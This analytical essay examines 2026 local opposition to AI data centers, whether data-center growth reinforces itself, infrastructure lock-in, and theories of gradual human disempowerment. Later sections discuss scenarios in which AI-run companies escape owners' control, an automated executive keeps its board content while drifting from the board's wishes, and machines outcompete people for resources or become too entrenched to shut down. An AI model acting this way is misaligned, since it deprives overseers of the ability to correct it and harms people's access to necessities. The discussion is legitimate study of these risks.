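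If refused projects do move, refusals would tend to push data centers toward places with weaker resistance, poorer residents or fewer rules. The cases in Texas and North Carolina suggest that the ability to withstand a lawsuit could matter as much as public opinion. Mahoney writes that data centers are more likely to be in communities of color, but gives no figures. Even if this is true, cheap land and old industrial zoning could explain it, rather than refusals elsewhere. None of this evidence shows that refusals have moved data centers toward poorer places.

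Moving also becomes harder as opposition spreads. The number of active opposition groups doubled to 833 across 49 states in early 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*). In the example of the ten towns, raising each town's chance of refusing from 75 to 95 percent raises the chance that they all refuse from about 6 to 60 percent. Local refusals may therefore have little effect on the total until nearly every town refuses, when the effect becomes large. The few places still willing would be in a strong position to demand money or stricter conditions, which could persuade some to remain willing.

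### Can resistance prevent gradual disempowerment?

The wave of opposition is relevant to a wider dispute about gradual disempowerment. Jedlička criticizes both Kulveit and colleagues and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who describes many smaller harms from AI accumulating until society collapses. In Jedlička's reading, both scenarios include feedback loops that make the danger worse but none that slow it down. He thinks that in both, technology follows its own logic while society merely absorbs the effects. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention as an open door, which people still have to decide to walk through.

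Jedlička expects people to organize against AI, others to organize in response, and countries to adopt it at different speeds, so the path could branch or reverse. He also argues that people react to what they believe about a technology, not just to its measured effects. For example, most studies find that data centers change household bills by only a few dollars a month, yet they became a symbol of the cost of living in the 2026 elections. In Texas, the organizer Matthew Rodriguez told Ruddock that rural voters connected tax breaks for data centers with the closing of their schools.

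The record clearly supports Jedlička's claim that resistance exists. The United States in 2026 does not fit a scenario in which society drifts toward disaster without meaningful opposition. But his argument also requires resistance to change the overall path, and so far it has mainly changed where companies build and on what terms.

Kulveit and colleagues' best reply is their paper's argument that economic power can be used to shape policy and public opinion. If AI makes its owners much richer, they can spend more on lawsuits, campaigns and persuasion, while everyone else has less to bargain with. Resistance could then be strong at first and weaken as AI's share of the economy grows. Jedlička's point that beliefs matter more than measured effects supports this reply, because persuasion campaigns try to change beliefs.

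The 2026 elections were an early test of whether money could overcome local opposition, and it mostly did not. A network linked to Leading the Future, a political committee whose donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent millions of dollars on races from South Carolina to Arizona, but Ruddock reports that it got little in return. An affiliated group spent heavily in Ohio, where ten towns and cities still voted to restrict large data centers. Money was more effective when used to sue or threaten to sue, as Hill County found. TechRadar also reports that developers have begun to contest refusals and win.

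One election is weak evidence against a prediction about decades. Kulveit and colleagues expect economic power to overwhelm voters once governments depend less on human work and taxes, and that had not happened by 2026. Their reply explains how resistance could fail but does not yet show that it is failing. The case for it would be much stronger if the industry persuaded state legislatures to overrule the local bans, several of which passed in Ohio with more than 70 percent of the vote. If those bans survived several more elections while AI companies kept growing richer, the case would be weaker.

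## Whether the growth of data centers reinforces itself

If the growth of data centers reinforces itself, local opposition can achieve more, because stopping one project also prevents some of the projects that would have followed. The same feedback would make the industry harder to stop once it was large. Premise 4, that changed surroundings make further growth easier, depends on this kind of feedback.

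To show that the growth of data centers reinforces itself, one has to trace a chain of effects from existing data centers to new ones and find evidence for every link. Fast growth isn't enough, because companies may want more data centers for reasons unrelated to the existing ones. The table sets out four possible chains, which are inferred by combining links from different sources.

| Loop | Links |
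|---|---|
| Shared infrastructure | Data centers prompt utilities and governments to add power lines, fiber and favorable rules; these make later sites quicker or cheaper to build; developers build more |
| Revenue | Data centers run AI services; the services earn money; companies spend it on more data centers and on influence over the rules for building them |
| Dependence | Data centers make AI services cheap and common; people and organizations come to rely on them; limits on data centers become costly; governments impose fewer limits |
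| Efficiency | A large AI industry pays for research that makes each task cheaper; people use so much more AI that total computing rises; companies build more data centers |

### How fast the industry is growing

The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, mostly for data centers. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) reports that the leading companies plan to spend $715 billion in 2026, more than the whole US energy sector invests in a year. Spending has kept pace with those plans. According to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84 percent more than a year earlier.

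The IEA's projections imply that $3.9 trillion will be spent on data centers worldwide between 2026 and 2030. That averages $780 billion a year, only slightly more than the leading companies planned to spend in 2026. The two figures don't cover exactly the same things, but the IEA clearly doesn't expect spending to keep growing 75 percent a year for several more years.

Sales of AI chips are also growing quickly, though more slowly than before. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with about sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

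Electricity use has grown more slowly than computing power, because newer chips do more work per watt. AI-focused data centers used 50 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. The IEA expects their electricity use to triple by 2030, or grow about 25 percent a year. A feedback loop of constant strength would produce steady percentage growth, so a slowdown from 50 to 25 percent would mean that the loops were weakening or had reached a limit.

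### A toy model

A small model with invented numbers illustrates what a loop needs to sustain growth. K is data center capacity, and E is favorable conditions, such as grid connections, permits and rules.

- Next year's K = K − cK + aE
- Next year's E = E − dE + bK

Each year, capacity (K) gains a times E and loses a share c as equipment wears out. Favorable conditions (E) gain b times K and lose a share d, for instance through repeals.

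Growth continues only if ab is greater than cd, just as an epidemic spreads only if each case causes more than one other. If d is 0.05, a unit of favorable conditions lasts 20 years on average. With a at 0.2, it adds 0.2 units of capacity a year, or 4 in total. If c is 0.1, each unit of capacity lasts 10 years on average, and with b at 0.1, it adds 1 unit of favorable conditions over that time. One unit of favorable conditions therefore leads to 4 more, and both quantities eventually grow by about 6.9 percent a year.

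Suppose voters repeal tax breaks and towns withdraw permits, and this resistance raises d to 0.3. One unit of E then leads to only 0.67 of a unit, and both quantities eventually shrink by about 2.7 percent a year. The break-even value of d is 0.2, so resistance that left d below 0.2 would slow the growth without stopping it.

The decline doesn't start immediately. The next table begins with capacity at 100 and growing steadily, then compares what happens with and without the resistance.

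| Years later | Capacity, no new resistance | Capacity, with resistance | Favorable conditions, with resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 84 |
| 1 | 107 | 107 | 69 |
| 3 | 122 | 111 | 52 |
| 5 | 139 | 109 | 44 |
| 9 | 182 | 99 | 37 |

Capacity rises for three more years even though resistance is already strong enough to reverse the growth, and it takes nine years to fall below its starting level. Record construction in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that opposition that year failed.

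The model has no outside demand, so capacity can't grow just because people want more AI. It also has no ceiling on growth, such as a shortage of chips. It treats connections, permits and laws as a single quantity, although a permit may lapse in two years and a law may stay in force for fifty. Durability matters a lot because if favorable conditions never decayed, d would be zero and growth would continue however small a and b were.

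Data centers also use up favorable conditions. A new site takes a grid connection that another developer wanted, so b is what data centers add minus what they use up. If they use up more than they add, b is negative and the loop can't sustain growth. Resistance may also depend on K, since people organize when data centers come near them. In that case d would rise as the industry grew, and growth would level off once d reached 0.2.

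### Shared infrastructure

There is good evidence that infrastructure attracts data centers. In the US, for example, they were built where fiber-optic cable ran along interstate highways. But nobody built those highways for data centers, so this doesn't show that data centers lead to new infrastructure that then attracts more of them.

Developers continue to build in the same places. The IEA defines a cluster as at least 500 MW of data centers within a radius of 100 kilometers, and finds that about 60 percent of the world's capacity is in such clusters. About 65 percent of the capacity now under construction is in existing clusters, as is nearly 55 percent of the capacity that developers have announced but not started building. In Virginia, nearly every planned project is in or next to the established cluster.

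These figures are weaker evidence of a self-reinforcing loop than they seem. If clusters have 60 percent of capacity and get roughly 60 percent of new construction, they are growing at about the same rate as everywhere else, and a strong loop should make them grow faster. The global average could hide strong loops in some places and congestion in others. Texas, where most new capacity will form new clusters, is quite different from Virginia.

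Data centers have already congested the queues for grid connections in some places. When Alberta tried to attract data centers, developers asked for 16 gigawatts of connections, more than the province's peak demand, and the grid operator imposed a temporary limit of 1.2 gigawatts. In Texas, the queue of large new users, mostly data centers, grew from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to over 230 in January 2026, compared with a record demand of 85 gigawatts in the state. Many of these requests are speculative, but they still take up engineers' time and delay the serious ones.

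Rules don't become congested in this way, so they may be more likely to make growth reinforce itself. By late 2025, at least 37 US states had tax incentives for data centers. Once most states offer a tax break, it no longer gives any state much advantage, but it still makes building cheaper for the whole industry.

The loop is weakest at the step where existing data centers create spare infrastructure that others can use. A better test would be to compare places that narrowly won an early data center with places that narrowly lost one, and see which had more data centers ten years later.

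### Revenue and influence

According to the IEA, the major providers of AI models reported five times as much revenue as a year earlier and three times as many active users. They spend much of this revenue on computing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

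But the revenue doesn't cover the cost of construction. Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from 2023 to early 2026. Their capital spending grew by about 70 percent a year, while their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before investment, grew by about 23 percent. If those trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that this happened in the second quarter.

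Oracle was already spending more than it brought in, while Microsoft wouldn't reach that point until 2028. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon had $1.2 billion left after capital spending in the year to March 2026, down from about $26 billion a year earlier, even though its operating cash flow had risen by 30 percent. All five companies are still profitable because accountants spread the cost of a building or a server over the years it is used.

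Much of the cash also comes from older businesses, such as advertising and online shopping, which would exist without AI data centers. Investors cover most of the shortfall. The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon sold bonds.

The weakest link in this loop is therefore between revenue and new capacity. Investors currently cover the shortfall in revenue based on their expectations. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* likewise attributes the finance to expected productivity, which the resulting AI may or may not deliver. A loop that depends on expectations can run faster than one that depends on earnings, but it can also stop more suddenly.

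There is less evidence that the growth of data centers reinforces itself through political influence. The industry's spending on the 2026 elections achieved little, but developers won some favorable conditions by suing small local governments.

### Dependence on AI services

A service is hard to limit once other activities rely on it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* suggests three signs that AI has become infrastructure: others organize their work around it, they need access to it to take part, and they can't replace it without serious disruption. If a hospital uses AI to write up patients' notes, the first sign is present, but the third is present only if the hospital no longer has the staff to write the notes without AI.

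Some official bodies already treat AI as something that others depend on. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that financial firms are becoming more closely connected because they use the same technologies and providers. The IEA reports that governments increasingly regard data centers as essential to security and economic competitiveness. Singapore paused new data centers in 2019 but has since invited applications for another 200 MW. This is consistent with data center growth reinforcing itself, but Singapore may also have acted because it was losing investment to its neighbors.

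The weakest link in this cycle is the idea that relying on AI makes people tolerate more construction. A limit on new data centers, such as Loudoun County's pause, doesn't switch off the existing ones. It could still hurt users if demand kept rising, because prices would go up or companies would ration their services. Even then, a single town's limit would have little effect on its residents, who can use AI that runs in another state. Dependence on AI services therefore can't explain why towns approve data centers, though it could deter a national government from imposing a lasting limit.

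Governments may come to depend on building data centers sooner than on the services the centers provide. The Bank of England says that AI investment has supported global growth. A government that stopped this investment would risk a recession and a fall in share prices, which would reduce many people's pensions. But this dependence evidently doesn't prevent every government from acting. China's leaders, including the president, have warned against building too many data centers, and developers there have canceled many projects.

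### More efficient AI and total use

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal after engineers made steam engines more efficient, because people found new uses for cheap steam power. Economists call the additional use a rebound effect. It offsets at least part of the saving, but total consumption rises only if it exceeds the saving.

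Suppose the energy and cost of an AI task both fall by half. Total energy use then rises only if people run more than twice as many tasks. It falls by 30 percent if they run 1.4 times as many and rises by 40 percent if they run 2.8 times as many.

The energy AI uses per task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA, and Google reported a 33-fold reduction for its typical text prompt in the year to May 2025. Ordinary chat now uses very little electricity. Ten billion text queries a day, roughly the number of internet searches worldwide, would use less than 1 percent of the electricity data centers consume, even if each used one watt-hour, which is a high estimate.

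AI's total electricity use has nevertheless risen, partly because people now use it for more energy-intensive tasks. Generating video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. Agents can also work all night unattended, so their use isn't limited by the time people have to read replies.

This looks like the pattern Jevons described, and efficiency probably did contribute, since long agent runs would have cost too much with the models of a few years ago. But people may use more AI mainly because it can do more. Chips are also scarce, so companies run nearly all they can get, and more efficient software lets them do more work with the same electricity. In that case, efficiency increases electricity use only if it leads companies to order more chips.

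Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Much of the growth in agent capacity therefore needed no additional computing capacity. The step in this loop with the weakest evidence is whether that growth also led companies to buy more chips, which few researchers have studied. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 523 studies of AI's environmental effects published up to the end of 2024 and found that only 11 percent considered systemic effects such as rebound, in which efficiency gains lead to more use.

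### What could break the loops

Debt could break the revenue loop. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England estimates the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 total. Their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. The Bank calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's own chips. If investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue, share prices would fall, borrowing would become more expensive, and companies would have to cancel projects.

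The borrowing also adds to competition for capital. Morningstar reports that the Bank thinks AI investment may be pushing up interest rates around the world. If so, a family with a new mortgage could be paying more interest because of data centers, even if it lives far from one.

Some effects of the buildout would outlast a crash, though. Many telecom companies went bankrupt after 2000, but their fiber stayed in the ground, and internet companies later used it cheaply. After an AI crash, the chips would be out of date within a few years, while the substations, rezoned land and tax laws would mostly remain. In the toy model, K would fall quickly and E slowly, so growth could resume from a better starting point.

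Equipment shortages are already slowing construction. Transformers take two to three years to arrive, gas turbines about five, and grid connections up to ten in some places, according to the IEA. The price of computer memory rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and a new chip factory takes about two years to start production. Microsoft cut its spending forecast for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, Fitzgerald reports. Generating power on site makes the turbine shortage worse, because a site that relies on its own gas plant needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than it uses.

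However, shortages tend to end because high prices encourage manufacturers to build factories. Once those factories exist, their owners want to keep them busy. For this reason, the IEA thinks data centers could use more electricity after 2030 than it currently projects, even though it considers very fast growth before then less likely.

Demand could also grow less than expected. In the IEA's "Headwinds" scenario, businesses adopt AI more slowly and providers struggle to make money from it, so investment falls. More efficient models would reduce the need for new data centers unless people responded by using much more AI. Many tasks would run well on small models, which use far less energy, but the IEA notes that competition and users' expectations lead companies to supply larger models than the tasks require.

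None of these forces depends on people deciding they want fewer data centers. A debt crisis would slow the industry without giving anyone more control over it, and the people who lost savings or paid for unused power lines would have less influence than before.

### How lock-in happens

A region is locked in to its data centers only if it has a better option that past investment and rules make too hard to switch to. A region that keeps its data centers because they are still its best option is not locked in, even if switching would be hard.

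The economist Brian Arthur showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) how small accidents can produce this state. His model is about rival technologies, but it also applies to regions. Suppose that half of all companies value region A at 10 and region B at 8, and the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Each company already in a region adds 0.1 to its value for the next arrival. Companies arrive in random order, and at first each chooses the region it prefers. But if A happens to get more than 20 companies ahead, even those that prefer B choose A, and B never catches up. This can happen even if B would have been better for everyone in the long run.

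The result depends on the advantage continuing to grow. If it stopped at 1.5 because the power lines were full, companies that preferred B would never switch, and the two regions would share the industry. Crowded grids could therefore prevent lock-in to a particular region, but they wouldn't prevent a country from becoming locked in to data centers in general.

Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power systems, described a broader effect that he called "technological momentum". He argued that people can shape a young system fairly easily, but that a large one is harder to change because of its equipment, its trained staff and the organizations that depend on it. One example is Wilson Dam in Alabama, which the US government began building during the First World War to power the production of explosives. The war ended before the dam was complete, but in 1933 the dam became part of the Tennessee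 Valley Authority, which brought electricity to rural households. Infrastructure that outlasts its original purpose can therefore still serve people well.

Research on "Anthropocene traps" applies similar ideas to whole societies. In biology, an evolutionary trap occurs when a change in the environment makes a once useful behavior harmful, as when seabirds eat plastic, mistaking it for food. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of the polycrisis*, identify 14 such traps for humanity and judge that 12 could be at an advanced stage. They find that 45 percent of the interactions between pairs of traps reinforce the traps, while only 3 percent dampen them.

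Globaia's *The Anthropocene Traps* explains how a trap develops. An innovation solves a real problem, and societies reorganize around it. Distance and complexity then hide its harms, until abandoning it becomes extremely difficult. One of the 14 traps is infrastructure lock-in, and Globaia lists data centers, along with railways and motorways, among the innovations that can lead to it. Globaia places this trap at the second-to-last stage, where the harms are hidden.

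This research is suggestive, but it rests on the participants' judgment. They were also looking for traps, which may help explain why they found so few interactions that weaken traps. In *Constraining the Technosphere*, Rogers (2026) claims more specifically that choices about sites and energy between 2025 and 2030 will shape pressure on the environment for decades. This is plausible for some choices. The IEA points out that a building's location and cooling design largely determine its efficiency, and that the design is difficult or expensive to change later.

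The infrastructure and agreements around data centers are more likely to create lock-in than the computers inside them. Operators replace chips every few years and could stop doing so, but power plants last for decades. Signed connection contracts bind Ireland's network companies, and Saline Township can't hold a referendum on its court settlement.

### Cities built around cars

Cars are probably the best historical comparison, because cities rebuilt their streets and changed their laws to accommodate them. In *Fighting Traffic* (2008), the historian Peter Norton describes how Americans before the 1920s regarded the street as a public space where people walked and children played. When cars began killing thousands of people a year, many city residents blamed the drivers. In 1923, about 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for a law that would have required a device in every car to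 limit its speed to 25 miles per hour.

Car dealers and manufacturers campaigned against the measure, and voters rejected it. The industry then promoted the word "jaywalker" for people who crossed where they liked, and helped write model traffic laws that kept pedestrians to crosswalks. Within about a decade, most people accepted that streets were mainly for cars.

This history fits part of the argument about data centers, because an industry's needs quickly became law and the law then made further growth easier. But Norton describes an organized campaign rather than an unintended drift. Many voters also wanted cars for themselves, whereas people who use AI gain little from having the data center in their own town.

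In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), the philosopher Ivan Illich called the result a "radical monopoly", in which one kind of product, rather than one brand, takes over a need that people used to meet in other ways. For example, once shops and jobs have moved to places that only drivers can reach, someone who would rather walk has to buy a car. AI would have a radical monopoly if people could no longer find work or deal with a government office without it. That would complete the dependence loop, because refusing to use AI would no longer be practical.

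Road building also provides the strongest evidence for a loop of this kind. In *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (2011), Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner found that when US cities added interstate highway lanes, driving on them increased in about the same proportion, so congestion did not improve. They separated the effect of new roads from the tendency to build roads where traffic is growing partly by using the 1947 highway plan, as Watten and colleagues later did for electricity prices. No study of data centers has yet established that adding grid capacity similarly causes demand to grow until it fills the new capacity.

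The effect also works in reverse. *Disappearing Traffic?* (Cairns, Atkins and Goodwin, 2002) reviewed more than 70 cases in which cities had closed roads or taken space away from cars. In half of them, at least 11 percent of the vehicles that had used those roads did not reappear on nearby roads. Some drivers had switched to other transport or stopped making the trip. If data centers behaved like traffic, some projects refused in one place would not be built elsewhere.

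Cities have removed even very large roads. San Francisco's voters refused to demolish the Embarcadero Freeway in 1986. An earthquake damaged it three years later, and the city tore it down and opened up the waterfront. Seoul demolished an elevated highway in 2003 and restored the stream underneath. Amsterdam took street space back from cars after protests in the 1970s over children killed in traffic.

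These reversals came decades after the roads were built, and most American cities still depend on cars. San Francisco reversed course only after an earthquake. All three cities had other ways to get around, including public transport and, in Amsterdam, bicycles, so removing a road didn't leave people stranded. Los Angeles had dismantled its large streetcar network by 1963, and has since spent many years and billions of dollars building a new rail system.

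## How people could lose influence without any hostile intent

Cities that rebuilt themselves around cars still had voters who could later decide to tear down a freeway. Premise 5 is that continued building for AI could eventually take that ability away. There are three arguments for how this might happen, one based on prices, one on competition between companies, and one on something close to natural selection among machines. None of them is specifically about data centers, so applying them to power lines and zoning is an inference.

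### Competition for land, energy and raw materials

Kulveit and colleagues begin with how people get what they need today. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn money, and because the customer has earned some too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and pay for work has made up about 60 percent for over a century. Their argument about resources has five steps:

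1. AI comes to do nearly all work, including the complex jobs that people moved into after earlier waves of automation.
2. Most income then goes to AI systems or their owners, so ordinary people account for a smaller share of spending.
3. Land, energy and raw materials are limited, and sellers supply whoever pays most.
4. The prices of these resources rise until many people cannot afford necessities, even though total output is growing.
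5. Companies stop maintaining the supply chains that people depend on, because serving AI pays better.

Entertainment and advice could stay cheap throughout, since they mostly require thinking, which AI would make abundant.

An invented example shows how people could grow richer and still get less energy. Suppose a country has 100 units of energy, and all buyers spend 5 percent of their income on it. People earn 95 and AI operations earn 5, so people get 95 units. Later, people's income doubles to 190, while that of AI operations grows to 570. People now have a quarter of all income and get only 25 units, because the price of energy has risen 7.6-fold. The country would have to expand its supply to 380 units to restore people's original 95. Real families would cut other spending before giving up nearly three quarters of their energy, so the example overstates the early losses.

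The fifth step is plausible for anything with high fixed costs. Bus routes and rural hospitals already close when too few paying customers remain, even if those customers need them badly.

The first two steps are the least supported by current evidence. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) write in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that AI's economic effects have so far been disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding. They also cite a study that found that AI development lowered labor's share of income across European regions, so the predicted shift may have begun on a small scale.

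Growiec and colleagues also model a possible later economy in which output requires physical capital, such as machines and computers, and cognitive work, which people or AI can do. As long as some essential tasks still need people, human work stays scarce and well paid. Once AI can do every essential task, physical capital becomes the bottleneck, and its share of income approaches 100 percent. If AI systems then control their own earnings and invest them, the human share of the economy shrinks toward zero, even if the AI systems respect every human property right.

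Suppose people own 99 percent of all capital and it grows by 3 percent a year, while AI systems own 1 percent and theirs grows by 10 percent. After about 70 years, AI systems would own as much capital as people, even though people's capital would have grown nearly eightfold. This would be relative disempowerment. The disempowerment could become absolute if the two economies came into conflict over energy, land or minerals, and the AI systems then stopped respecting human property. Inequality among people might fall during this time, so it would be a poor warning sign of disempowerment.

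### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2021) describes a scenario in which competition between companies causes people to lose influence. It starts with software that helps managers make profitable decisions. The software soon does most of the managers' work, and companies that decline to use it fall behind. Largely automated companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, which Critch calls the "production web", begin to trade mostly with one another because they can make deals faster that way. Eventually they can operate without any input from companies outside the web, and most of their workers have left with generous retirement packages.

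For a long time this looks like good news. People get plenty of cheap goods, so nobody can show the harm to consumers that competition law is meant to prevent. Countries with loose regulations boom, and stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. By the time people realize that the companies are not serving their long-term interests, the facilities are too well defended and too necessary for meeting basic needs to shut down. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air.

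Critch tells several versions of this story. Software replaces managers first in one and engineers first in another, but both end the same way. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one person, the others keep going and that person catches up. Stopping or fixing a single company would achieve little if competition pushed another into its place. If one town refused a data center and it was built in the next town instead, that would be a small example of the same process.

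The industries in the story are also the ones that build data centers and power them, but some are more competitive than others. One commenter who admired the post still doubted its assumption that companies always make the most efficient change. Customers can rebel, and large companies can stay inefficient for years. Utilities are a good example, since slow management rarely puts a regulated monopoly out of business.

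Critch's story also requires people to notice the danger too late. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval caused by people's expectations of advanced AI before the AI arrives, just as a false rumor about a bank can cause a real run on it. The 2026 campaigns against data centers seem to fit his account better than Critch's story, in which the public is content. But in the story a flood of cheap goods wins people over, and that hasn't happened yet.

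According to Kulveit and colleagues, by 2024 Critch estimated a 50 percent chance that people would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI and go extinct as a result. That estimate is a personal judgment. The stories explain how this could happen but don't show how likely it is.

### Substrate needs convergence

A much smaller group of writers thinks the danger would remain even if every AI system started out with the same goals as people. *Substrate Needs Convergence* introduces their theory, which Forrest Landry developed. It concerns fully self-sufficient machine systems, which mine, manufacture and repair everything they need. According to the theory, such a system cannot, even in principle, remain compatible with biological life, and the only safe course is never to build one.

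*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* sets out the reasoning in nine steps, condensed here to six:

1. No system, however intelligent, can foresee all the effects of its own actions, upgrades and repairs.
2. Some of its parts will therefore change in ways it did not intend, and some of the changed parts will be better at lasting, growing or spreading.
3. Selection favors those parts.
4. Holding this selection in check requires more control than any system can have.
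5. Machines and living things need incompatible conditions, and machines have the advantage.
6. The machines therefore make the Earth uninhabitable in the long run, whatever goals they started with.

Of these arguments, this one most resembles niche construction, because the parts change their surroundings in ways that favor more parts like themselves. The argument's first three steps are reasonable. Defenders and critics in the article's comments agree that the fourth step, about control, is the crux.

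The article supports that step with a comparison rather than a proof. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule, because the errors cancel out. They cannot predict the paths of three bodies orbiting one another for long, because small errors grow. If the world is more like the three bodies, an AI system could not model it well enough to control its own effects. When a reader asked for a link to a proof, a defender answered that people would first have to understand the overall shape of the argument.

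But people can often control things they cannot predict. The James Webb Space Telescope follows an unstable orbit, so small errors in its path grow. Engineers keep it in place by firing its thrusters briefly every few weeks, which works because each correction comes before the errors grow too large.

Engineers don't always know what to measure, and engineering disasters often come from something that nobody thought to check. At Boeing, for example, a door panel blew out of an airliner in flight even though the company had strengthened its controls after two earlier crashes. A system that kept redesigning itself would keep creating new things to check.

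This is a good reason to expect failures, but it doesn't show that they must accumulate until nothing survives. Whether they do depends on how fast an unwanted change spreads compared with how fast the system finds and removes it. If each changed part produces half a copy on average before it is removed, one fault leads to only two changed parts in total. If it produces 1.5 copies, the change can spread without limit. A proof of impossibility would have to show that some change must eventually average more than one copy, however intelligent the system is and however many resources it devotes to checking.

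The article compares the changed parts to cancer cells, most of which the immune system destroys. It then leaves open how likely an AI system would be to do better or worse than the immune system, which is hard to reconcile with a claim of impossibility.

An unstoppable change might well turn up given unlimited time. How long it would take matters, because a system that stayed safe for a million years would be compatible with life for any purpose people care about. Landry has estimated that the whole process would take less than 500 years.

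The step about incompatible needs is also doubtful. Chip factories use chemicals and temperatures that would kill a person, but keep them inside sealed equipment. Data centers run at room temperatures people find comfortable. Different needs can even reduce competition, as they do between birds that eat different seeds. The theory's stronger point is that people have a reason to protect the living world, because they would die with it, and self-sufficient machines would have no such reason. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about governments that no longer need their citizens.

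One commenter suggests that an AI system that cared about people would foresee the danger and shut itself down in time. The reply is that this assumes the system would keep caring long enough, and according to the theory, it would not. The claim of impossibility therefore remains unproved, but it is still sensible to ask whether systems that start out safe would stay safe.

### Which assumptions hold in 2026

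| Argument | Autonomy | Ownership | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource competition | AI does most of the work | Most income goes to AI systems or a few owners | Resources go to the highest bidder |
| Production web | Companies run without human managers or workers | People may own the companies but cannot steer them | Companies that automate faster drive out the others |
| Substrate needs convergence | Machines mine, build and repair everything they need | Makes no difference | Parts that last and spread replace the others |

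The assumptions about competition and markets hold best. Companies are racing to build, and wholesale electricity mostly goes to whoever will pay. Exceptions include local networks that connect customers in order of application.

The assumption that most income goes to AI systems or their owners is not yet true. People and their companies own the data centers, and most people still live on wages or pensions. AI systems are quickly becoming more autonomous in software, but people still choose the data center sites and sign the contracts.

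Self-sufficiency is the furthest away. Technicians replace worn parts, and factory workers have to make the transformers, which can take two to three years to arrive. Nothing like the machine ecosystem in Landry's theory exists, so there is no direct evidence for or against the theory.

### Whether owners would let it happen

In the comments on Critch's post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked why the shareholders in the story do so badly. He argued that if a company's AI worked for its owners, it would pay them, explain the situation to them, and help them get food and water if these ran short. He concluded that the story works only if the AI systems are misaligned in the ordinary sense of pursuing something their owners don't want.

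Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. In his example, a board of directors at first meets regularly with its automated chief executive. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them, even though the system warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would like all boards to stop delegating this way, but stopping alone would put its own company at a disadvantage. Christiano answered that a system that keeps its owners content while drifting away from what they want is a central example of misalignment.

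They disagree partly about a word, but also about the factual question of how much it costs a company to keep serving people. Christiano thinks it costs very little. He estimates that if an owner saved 95 percent of income while everyone else saved 99 percent, the owner's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. (If growth is proportional to saving, the loss is nearer a third.) But in the model by Growiec and colleagues, people's share almost vanishes, because the human economy stays relatively stagnant while AI systems own the booming part. Much therefore depends on who owns the part that grows fast.

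Another commenter, the researcher Carl Shulman, pointed out that a handful of powerful governments could force a slowdown. They have regulated companies over far smaller dangers than extinction, and honest AI advisers would warn them. But Critch thought each step could be too small to make those governments meet and act.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the human owner of a corporation run by AI agents would not naturally let an AI spend the company's assets on its own goals. It also argues that people would keep the power to vote and to regulate AI.

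These objections make extinction by the production web look less likely, provided that AI systems reliably do what their owners want. They are much less reassuring for people who own nothing. A company that does exactly what its shareholders want can still outbid a farmer for water. In Saline Township, the developer and landowners sued over their own project and got what they wanted, while residents with no stake in it lost out.

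### Who owns the capital

If wages disappeared, people might still own the machines, but a typical person owns very little capital. The Gini coefficient measures how unequally something is shared, from 0 if everyone has the same amount to 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies, according to figures that Growiec and colleagues cite. Ownership of technology startups is even more concentrated.

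Growiec and colleagues think that governments could change this through "universal basic capital", which gives everyone a right to part of the income from capital. This would only work if people couldn't sell their holdings, because otherwise a few buyers would soon accumulate them again. Taxing machines and computers to fund a basic income could have a similar effect. A tax on the use of AI software would work at first, but in their model it eventually raises almost nothing, because nearly all income ends up going to the owners of the hardware.

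A public scheme of this kind would make people depend on the state at the same time as the state stopped depending on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this moves the problem from the economy to politics without solving it. Norway is a partial counterexample, since it has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a healthy democracy, though it was a democracy long before it found oil.

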